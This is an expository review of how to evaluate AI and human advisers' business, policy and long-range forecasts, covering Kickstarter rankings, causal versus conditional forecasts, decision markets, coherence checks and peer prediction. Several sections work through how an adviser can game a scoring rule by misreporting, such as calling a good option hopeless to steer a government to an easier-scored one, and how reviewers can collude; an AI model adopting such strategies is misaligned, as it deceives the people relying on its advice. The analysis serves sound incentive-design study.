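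It is easier to show that AI advice improves documents than that it raises earnings. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who did not. The comparison covered only 52 students and had a p-value of 0.047. Nobody yet knows whether the better plans would make more money.

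### Predicting which ventures succeed

Researchers can test a model's business judgement more quickly by asking it to predict outcomes. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an earlier study that compared models' opinions of business plans with those of human experts. The models and the experts could agree and both be wrong. Some of the models also gave different opinions when the researchers swapped the order of two plans.

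Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided both problems. They collected predictions about 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, before the outcomes were known. Nineteen language models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and judged which project in each pair would raise more. Each model judged every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the researchers counted wins to produce its ranking. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

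The table compares the best model with the people. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was perfect, and 0 means it had no relation to the true order. The last column shows the total raised by the five projects a forecaster ranked highest, divided by the total raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
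|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The written summaries left out the pictures and videos that a backer would normally see, which may have hurt people's rankings more than the models'. In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, the correlations were slightly lower, but the strongest models again did well.

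The managers ranked the projects poorly but would have invested well, because the score in the last column depends largely on whether a forecaster's top five included two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. These two raised 78% of the money that went to the five most-funded projects, so any forecaster who picked both scored at least 78%, and one who missed both could score at most 27%. The best investor scored 50%, having picked only one of them.

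Ranking ventures well is different from improving one. A forecaster can rank a gadget above an app by predicting only which will raise more money as it stands, but to advise the app's maker, the forecaster needs to know how much more the app would raise if she changed, say, the price or the video. Csaszar and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the outcome depends mainly on the market's response rather than on how well the evaluator carries out a plan. In Kenya, the results depended a lot on what owners chose to do and how well they did it.

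The Kickstarter results show how large the difference can be. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software would have been right on 192 of the 221 pairs with one of each. With coin tosses for the other pairs, it would have put about 69% of all pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor did. The rule is easy to pick in hindsight, and Gemini did better. But the rule would be useless to the maker of the travel app that raised $14, who can't turn her app into a physical product. To test whether a model could help her, researchers would have to ask it which of several changes would raise the most extra money, then assign those changes at random to similar projects and compare the results.

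## Policy advice: the option not taken is never observed

The Kenyan trial could measure the adviser's effect because 318 owners went without it. A government usually has no such comparison group. It either raises a tax or doesn't, and nobody sees how the year would have gone under the other choice. Gleditsch's *One without the Other?* (2022) argues that policy prescriptions are predictions because they entail claims about future consequences. Advice to raise the tax entails at least two such claims, one for each choice, and only the claim about the choice the government makes can be checked.

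### Ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts

An ordinary forecast might give the probability of a recession next year. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a recession if the opposition wins this year's election. A causal forecast estimates how much an opposition win would raise or lower the probability of a recession. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes the first two as P(*Y*) and P(*Y* | *X*). For causal questions it uses P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where "do" means that somebody makes *X* happen instead of waiting to see whether it does. The effect of *X* is that probability minus the probability of *Y* if somebody prevented *X*.

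Conditional and causal forecasts differ when something else influences both the condition and the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins because the economy is already bad, and the economy then stays bad. The table illustrates such a case with invented numbers.

| Economy before the vote | Probability | Chance the opposition wins | Chance of recession, whoever wins |
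|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The ordinary forecast is 0.30. If the opposition wins, the economy was probably weak, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If the opposition loses, it is 0.18. Both figures are correct, and a forecaster who gave them in many such elections would be perfectly calibrated. But the election result has no effect on the economy here.

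The gap can even have the opposite sign from the effect. Suppose an opposition government would cut the risk of recession by five percentage points, to 0.45 in a weak economy and 0.05 in a sound one. The forecast probability of recession is then 0.37 if the opposition wins, still about twice the 0.18 if it loses. A voter who took that gap for the effect of an opposition win would vote against the party that makes a recession less likely.

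To remove the influence of the common cause, a forecaster can compare the risk under the two election results within each state of the economy, then average over the states. The risk is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 with an opposition win and 0.30 without one. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no background variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The forecaster must include every important common cause and leave out anything the election changes, such as business confidence after the vote, because including it would hide part of the election's effect.

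People often treat conditional forecasts as causal. In FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey said conditional forecasting would make the relative value of climate policies "unmistakably clear". In its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and presents the answers as a way to study policy. But AI might advance slowly because of a war, which would bring risks of its own.

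FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports that Claude Opus 5 gave a conditional forecast of 62% for a world where the US Congress had imposed a pause within weeks. The model reasoned that Congress would act that fast only after a shock, which would also do damage. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to the question, but "worse than useless" to someone deciding whether to support a pause.

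### How scoring can reward bad advice

Suppose a government scores its adviser only on the options it takes. Option A would succeed with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.1. The adviser knows both figures, and the government takes whichever option the adviser rates higher. An honest adviser gets A chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An adviser who calls A hopeless but is truthful about B gets B chosen and expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, a better score because lower is better. The government's chance of success has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Nobody can detect this from the record of many such decisions, because the only forecasts that can be checked are the 10% forecasts for B, and about 10% of those projects succeed.

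The Brier score is still proper for any single question, but the adviser's answers now determine which question the government scores, and B is the easier one. Measuring skill instead would remove the reward for lying, since both advisers would have a skill of 0 relative to the base rate of the projects chosen. However, it would give the adviser no reason to prefer A.

Paying for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem either. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that organisations use decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and the market cancels all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert could profit from misleading such a market. Suppose a company will invest in solar or wind power, and the market forecast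 gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade knows that solar's chance is really 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she is paid for her solar correction, which improves the expected Brier score by (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9.

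In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can give experts a strict reason to be honest in a decision market if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not take. Both expect the same results from the options that might be taken, so any given report would earn both the same expected score. Their honest reports differ, so no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best choice for both.

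### Choosing at random

The remedy that Chen and colleagues offer is to give every option some chance and to divide the score by that chance. If the decision maker takes option *a* with probability *d*ₐ, and the forecast for it has an expected penalty of *s*ₐ, the total expected penalty is

∑ *d*ₐ × (*s*ₐ ÷ *d*ₐ) = ∑ *s*ₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same penalty as if the government had tried every option and scored every forecast, and can no longer reduce it by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one question from each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry more weight.

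Suppose the government takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The honest adviser now expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The adviser who calls A hopeless expects 0.50 for that claim and 0.09 for B, or 0.59 in total.

One drawback of this scheme is that the penalty varies widely. When the honest adviser's government takes A, the penalty is about 0.26 whatever happens. When it takes B, the rule multiplies the penalty by 20, so if B then succeeds, the adviser receives a penalty of 16.2 for an honest forecast of 10%. The standard deviation of the penalty is about 1.1, more than three times its average. An evaluator would need around 126 such decisions to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1. If B's chance of being chosen were 1% instead of 5%, the number would be about 650, and few governments make that many comparable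 decisions.

The other drawback is that the government must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. In this example it takes the worse option one time in 20, which loses it one success in every 50 decisions. It could make the bad choice rarer, but the penalties would then grow, and Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no limit as the chance of that choice approaches zero. They also doubt that anyone would believe the threat, and describe a manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers as "simply not credible behavior". A finance minister's threat to draw lots and adopt a policy that every adviser opposed would be even harder to believe.

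Later work has dealt more with the risk of large payouts than with the harm from bad choices. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves that risk to a third party. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses such scores to train programs whose reports guide a decision in a simulation, where bad choices do no harm.

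A government can avoid random choices by asking one adviser for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest offering the adviser a share of the profit. A refinement that fits their general construction pays the adviser 1 for a success and subtracts the Brier penalty. If the recommended option has probability *q* and the adviser states *p*, the expected payment is

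*q* − [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The adviser does best by stating *p* = *q* and recommending the option with the highest *q*. Option A is worth 0.25 to the adviser and B only 0.01. But the method works for only one adviser at a time and gives no trustworthy figure for the rejected options. It also requires a definition of success, which people often disagree about in politics.

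### How AI systems do on conditions and causes

AI systems that nearly match professionals on ordinary questions have done worse on conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before his November 2026 post and found that the models of the time did significantly worse, as if they did not fully understand what a condition was. He gives no figures. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

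Researchers have also turned to simulated worlds, where they can observe the outcome of the option not taken. Freeciv is a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival peoples found cities, develop technology and fight. A researcher can save a game, change one thing and play on from both versions. In 2017, the US intelligence research agency IARPA proposed scoring people's counterfactual forecasts on *Civilization* games.

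Lee and colleagues first tried this with language models in June 2026. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast what would follow. They then forecast again, assuming that one civilisation had become a republic or received 500 pieces of gold, and the researchers edited the saved game to match. For all nine models, the second forecast was closer to what happened in the edited game than the first would have been, though on average the Brier score improved by no more than about 0.06. In a control test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score barely moved (0.165, against 0.169 without the condition). With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360. The model was therefore responding to the change and not just to the word "if", but it forecast the changed game badly. The researchers call these runs demonstrations.

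*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), the fuller study, came out in November. The researchers continued each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60, with different random numbers each time. The share of continuations in which an event occurs is very close to its true probability, so they could score 24 models by the squared distance between the forecast and that probability. For conditional questions, they told the models one fact about the later game and estimated the true probability from only the continuations in which that fact held.

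| Forecast of the event, once the fact is known | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Language models, after hearing the fact | 0.119 |
| Language models, keeping their first forecast | 0.117 |
| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they got the size of the change wrong, so on average the new information didn't make their forecasts more accurate. No model did better than the base rate. The last row shows that a forecaster who knew the true probability and ignored the fact would have had about an eighth of the models' error. Most of that error therefore came from not knowing how Freeciv games tend to go, rather than from misjudging how much the fact mattered.

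The causal questions in this study used an epidemic model instead of Freeciv. The AI models forecast new infections among 5,000 simulated people after a vaccine had reached 25%, 50% or 90% of them. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But the prompt included how well the vaccine worked, and the researchers imposed the vaccination themselves, so no hidden factor could have influenced both vaccination and infections. They also scored only the forecast number of infections with the vaccine, while a health minister deciding whether to buy it needs to know the difference in infections with and without it. On the same questions without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat textbook epidemic equations that used only the information in the report.

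Neither paper tests for the mistake in the election example, though Freeciv makes such a test possible. It would require asking about the same event in the same game twice, once with the condition observed and once with it imposed, and comparing each answer with the correct answer to that question.

Evidence from real interventions is more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects before they could have learned the results. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 questions from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' uncertainty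 estimates were also fairly well calibrated. For all but the oldest model, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

These are causal forecasts, and they were checked against real results. However, they cover a favourable selection of policies. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions and could match only 1,459 to results closely enough for the main analysis, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. Other ways of using a model may not work as well. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used language models to imitate the participants in vaccination trials. Models without training on numerical data misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimated effects varied erratically in sign and size. Models trained on such data could reproduce the rates without learning how an intervention changes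 them.

### From Freeciv to governments

In his case for Freeciv, Alexander suggests that the gaps in accuracy between a model's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and in the world, even if the two are not equally hard to forecast. If a model is much worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones about the same game, unfamiliarity with the game can't easily explain the difference.

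So far, the evidence that results from simulations carry over to the real world concerns ordinary forecasts. Lee and colleagues found that models set the upper part of their ranges too low in Freeciv. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded a figure that at most 25% should have exceeded. The models made the same error on historical US measles data, where the share was 82% at 20 weeks. Model rankings in the simulations correlated at 0.90 with rankings on Metaculus's FutureEval and at 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only at 0.37 with the institute's own ForecastBench. After the researchers allowed for general capability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero, so the simulations may mostly measure which models are more capable overall.

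Causal knowledge seems the least likely part to carry over from Freeciv to real policy. Whether becoming a republic helps a civilisation in Freeciv follows from rules that programmers wrote, and a model may have read them, but there is no such rulebook for how a minimum wage affects employment. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas firms and voters change their behaviour when a policy changes. A model that confuses conditions with causes in Freeciv should not be trusted to compare policies. Telling them apart is easier in the game than in real policy, so a model that succeeds in Freeciv may still fail outside it.

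### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Policy forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. The cost-loss model assumes that protective action doesn't affect the probability of the event, just as sending out a repair crew doesn't make a tornado any less likely. But a health ministry that closes schools is trying to change the probability of the event.

Suppose hospitals will overflow with probability 0.8 if the ministry does nothing and 0.1 if it acts. An adviser announces 80%, the ministry acts, and the hospitals probably cope. The adviser's expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. The warning was correct and may have saved many lives, but its score makes it look like a false alarm.

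If the ministry acts whenever the announced figure is above 50%, no figure can be accurate. A figure above 50% lowers the probability of overflow to 10%, and any other figure leaves it at 80%. If the ministry's response is gradual, an accurate announcement may exist. For example, if the probability falls in a straight line from 80% when the adviser announces 0% to 10% when the adviser announces 100%, an announcement of 47% is accurate because hospitals then overflow about 47% of the time. Announcing 90% would reduce the risk to 17%, but an adviser rewarded only for accuracy would have a reason to give the milder warning.

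Advice can also bring about the outcome it predicts. If an adviser says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a ministry cuts a school programme's budget because an adviser called it hopeless, the poor results that follow will seem to confirm the advice.

A single figure is impossible, but the adviser can give two, 0.8 if the ministry does not act and 0.1 if it does. Neither depends on how the ministry responds to the announcement. If the ministry acts, an evaluator can score the 0.1 but not the 0.8, which was the reason for acting.

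### What pilots and natural experiments can supply

A randomised pilot lets an evaluator check the forecasts for both options. If a ministry tries a job-training scheme in 50 towns chosen at random from 100, the adviser can forecast the employment rate with and without the scheme, and the evaluator can compare both forecasts with the results. Random selection also prevents the adviser from steering the test toward the easier question. The pilot provides the random choice that Chen and colleagues require, and a government may accept it because the worse option affects only some towns for a year or two, and officials usually don't yet know which option is worse.

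Like the trial with Kenyan business owners, a pilot shows only the average difference between the groups, which may differ from the policy's effect nationally. Trained jobseekers in a small pilot may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to their neighbours, in which case the benefit shrinks when everyone receives the training. Results also vary between places. In an older collection that Vivalt uses for comparison, predicting a study's result by combining the other studies of the same intervention and outcome gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. That is larger than Astra's median error, although the two sets of studies differ.

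Natural experiments use differences that nobody randomised. Two of the 39 studies that Vivalt initially collected are natural experiments, one on banning phones in schools and one on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with US food benefits. Both compare changes over time in places with and without the policy. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which nobody can observe. Schools might ban phones because their results are already slipping, and a common cause would then distort the comparison, as one did in the election forecast.

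Some decisions can't be tested with a pilot or by comparing similar places. A country can't join a currency union in half its towns, and it will rarely find another country in the same position that chose differently by chance. An evaluator can still score the adviser's forecast for the option the government took and test the adviser on pilots of smaller, related policies. A good record on those pilots is some reason to trust the adviser's comparison of the two options, but a weaker one if the policies that governments can pilot are also easier to forecast.

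## Long-range and rare events: judging before the outcome is known

Some forecasts are needed long before anyone can check them. In July 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch's AI forecaster on a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely it was that the US infection rate would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The explanation included the number of viruses that cause colds (more than 200), the project's own estimate that it will need at least five to seven years to bring a product to market, and the possibility that few people would regularly use a nasal spray against a mild illness.

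Nobody can score the 7% before 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the United States does not routinely count colds. Alexander instead compared it with 8.8% from a rival AI system from Preseen and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster, whose answer depended on how she read an ambiguity in the question. The three answers were close, but he could not check whether any of them was accurate. Even knowing the outcome would help him little. If the rate does not halve, forecasters who said 1% and 20% will both have seen what they expected.

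### How much data a rare event needs

Events that are rare, not distant, cause the same trouble. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly risk of a severe pandemic at 1% and another puts it at 2%. A government with a cost-loss ratio of 0.015 should prepare if the second adviser is right and not if the first is. Suppose it starts with even odds on the two advisers and updates them every year. A pandemic is twice as likely under the second adviser's figure, so a year with one doubles the odds in that adviser's favour. A year without one is slightly less likely under that figure (0.98 against 0.99), so it lowers the odds by about 1%. If the true risk is 2%, the logarithm of the odds rises each year by an average of

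0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0039.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the logarithm has to rise by ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 770 years. If the true risk is 1%, reaching 20 to 1 in the first adviser's favour takes about 960 years. A century of records typically moves the odds only to about 3 to 2. The calculation also assumes that the years are independent and the risk never changes, which is not true of pandemics over 770 years.

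Forecasters can sometimes gather evidence by covering many places instead of waiting many years. Finley collected 2,803 forecasts in three months because he covered 18 districts twice a day. But a pandemic that reaches one country usually reaches the others, so observing 77 countries for ten years provides far less evidence than 770 independent years would.

A catastrophe can also make it impossible to reward a good forecast. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm can pay the adviser only when it survives, the adviser does best to answer zero, whatever she believes.

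### Coherence

An evaluator can check whether an adviser's probabilities fit together before any outcomes are known. A forecaster who gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds will fall by at least half cannot consistently give a 5% chance that it will fall by at least a quarter by the same date. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested language models on ten such rules. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Another is that the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A* should equal the probability of both. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model could not see its other answers. They use "consistency" to mean that probabilities fit together, whereas Murphy used it to mean that a forecast matches the forecaster's belief.

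Breaking these rules reduces accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 both that a candidate will win and that she will not. Whatever happens, one forecast has a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, a total of 0.52. Giving 0.5 to both would have reduced the total to 0.50, so we know before the election that the forecaster could have done better. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error in every possible outcome.

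Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence in a similar way, but with the logarithmic score. They imagined that the forecaster's probabilities were prices in a market. A trader who moves a price from *p* to *r* receives ln *r* − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome, which is why they call it an arbitrage measure. In the election example, the trader moves both prices to 0.5, loses 0.182 on the statement that proves true and gains 0.223 on the one that proves false, for a certain profit of 0.041. In general, if a forecaster gives *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

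−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)],

which is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. The researchers counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, about what the pair 0.5 and 0.6 would give. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites for more than half the questions.

The outcomes of all the questions were already known, so Paleka and colleagues could also check whether less coherent forecasters had worse Brier scores. The table gives the correlations, where a positive figure means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

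| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlations are only a little higher than those between Brier scores and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam (0.55 and 0.38). Stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the result. The sample was also small, and they left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25. They have since used the method in 3,000 checks on questions that settle in 2028, for which no other method is available yet.

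A coherent forecaster can still be useless. Answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and a forecaster who is certain that nothing will ever change can be perfectly coherent. Coherence does not limit the error either. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.9 probability of winning and a 0.1 probability of not winning, and she loses, the total squared error is 1.62, more than three times that of the incoherent pair.

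Forcing a model to be coherent does not necessarily help either. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove the trader's profit, the answers became more coherent on the checks they had used, but did not reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change reduces the total squared distance from them from 0.040 to 0.025, but it makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

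Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise each of them. They tested it on 1,587 questions with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. The table compares this method with other ways of revising the forecasts. Incoherence here means that probabilities that should add up to 1 do not.

| Revision | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence |
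|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Combining ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed all the incoherence, but one of them made the forecasts worse. When the trained model was not given the reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from evidence that the forecaster had found for one question but not used for another. Coherence checks are a good way to find faults in an adviser's long-range forecasts, but passing them is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

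### Agreement between advisers

Alexander's check on the 7% relied on agreement, which is most informative when the advisers' errors are independent. Suppose every adviser's forecast has the same error of about four percentage points, plus a separate error of about three. A single adviser will typically be off by about five points. Averaging a hundred advisers' forecasts removes nearly all of the separate errors, but the average is still off by about four points. Two of these advisers would typically differ by only about four points, and a user could easily mistake their closeness for accuracy.

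AI forecasters can make the same error for many reasons. They usually run on one of a few leading language models, which learned from much of the same text, and they search the same web. If journalists have been too gloomy about cold vaccines, FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems may be too. Some agreement is copying, as when GPT-4.5 repeated the market prices in its prompt. The human superforecaster's answer is better evidence than the second AI system's, though she may have read the same articles.

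Economists have tried to make agreement more informative by paying for it. The simplest scheme, one of more than 25 that Lehmann reviews, rewards two people if their answers match. It began as a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player is unlikely to know the species. Paying for matching answers therefore discourages people from using knowledge that others lack, so at best it produces common knowledge.

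Peer prediction tries to correct this by treating one person's answer as evidence about another's. Suppose 20% of the papers sent to a journal are good, and a reviewer likes a good paper with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. A reviewer who likes a paper should then expect the next reviewer to like it with probability 0.5, and one who dislikes it should expect 0.33. The journal asks the reviewer only whether she liked the paper, converts her answer into 0.5 or 0.33, and gives that probability a Brier score based on the next reviewer's answer. If she liked the paper and the next reviewer is honest, her expected penalty is 0.25 if she says so and 0.28 if she lies.

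The weakness is that honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest. If all the reviewers agree to say they dislike everything, each receives a penalty of 0.11 every time, while honest reviewers receive an average penalty of 0.23. Lehmann reports an experiment in which online workers playing a simple version of this game soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so peer prediction might do better on hard forecasting questions, where people need an incentive to make an effort.

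In the Bayesian truth serum, a related method, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer, so the organiser does not need to know figures such as the 20% in advance. In most tests, researchers have told participants only that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Participants answered more honestly, but this is evidence for the effect of the announcement rather than of the formula.

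Reciprocal scoring was designed for forecasts that nobody can settle. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They illustrate how this could succeed or fail with three people who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after building a serious model. None of them would gain by giving a different number from the others, so they could agree on any of these. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads to the same number, the others have to do it too to win.

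Karger and colleagues tested the method with 1,284 online participants on questions whose outcomes became known. Participants paid for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those paid under a proper score, and both groups were more accurate than participants who were not rewarded for accuracy. Lehmann points out that this differs from two equal teams predicting each other, because participants probably assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. In a second study, two teams of accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, but nobody can check whether both were right, because the deaths under the policies not adopted can't be observed.

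For rare events, Lehmann cites a study in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. A consensus of 2% at least provides a number to compare each forecast with, whereas the outcome will almost always be "no".

Using AI advisers in place of people would weaken reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues answer the Iberian lynx problem with large teams. If each forecaster has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody on a team of 50 finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can assume that someone on the other team has too. But if the team is 50 copies of one model running the same searches, they will all find the article or all miss it, and the chance that they miss it stays near 90%. Two teams of such copies could also predict each other almost perfectly while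 making the same mistakes.

Even among people, skill at predicting others is hard to interpret. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting other people's forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the best predictors of others may also understand opposing arguments best. But someone with an unusual view who assumes that others share it will predict them badly even if the view is correct. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) used peer predictions to help decide how much to pay its experts. Specialists in digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own, guessed that their colleagues' median probability of such minds by 2040 would be 42%, but it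 was 50.5%. A more accurate guess would not have shown that they knew more about 2040.

### Early questions as stand-ins

An evaluator who cannot wait until 2040 might ask about something that will happen sooner. Suppose a large trial of a spray that prevents colds has a 28% chance of succeeding by 2030. If it succeeds, the chance that infections halve by 2040 is 20%, and if it fails, the chance is 2%. Then

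0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07,

which happens to match FutureSearch's answer. In 2030 an evaluator could score the 28%, but not the 20% or the 2%. An adviser who believed that a successful trial would raise the chance to 60% would forecast 18% for 2040 and get exactly the same score in 2030. The trial result would still be useful to someone deciding whether to fund the project, because it would raise or lower the forecast. It just would not show which adviser had understood the link between the trial and the infection rate.

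The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether early questions can identify good long-range forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Their records would therefore not help an evaluator decide whether to believe the people who said 0.4% or those who said 7%.

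Nobody can measure long-range accuracy yet, so this does not prove that short-range accuracy is irrelevant to it. The records were also too similar to separate people well. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive" and proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy. More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030, including some about AI's effect on the economy, which are closer to what people want to know about the long run.

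### A record in other fields

An AI forecaster's skill at predicting elections and company results, where the best systems now nearly match professionals, may not transfer to questions about colds in 2040. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. GPT-4o and human participants received the same evidence about 100 advances in AI and predicted what would happen. The people were right on 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%, barely better than chance. Many of the advances had already happened when the people took part, so some may have half-remembered the results, although the researchers told them to skip any question they recognised. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

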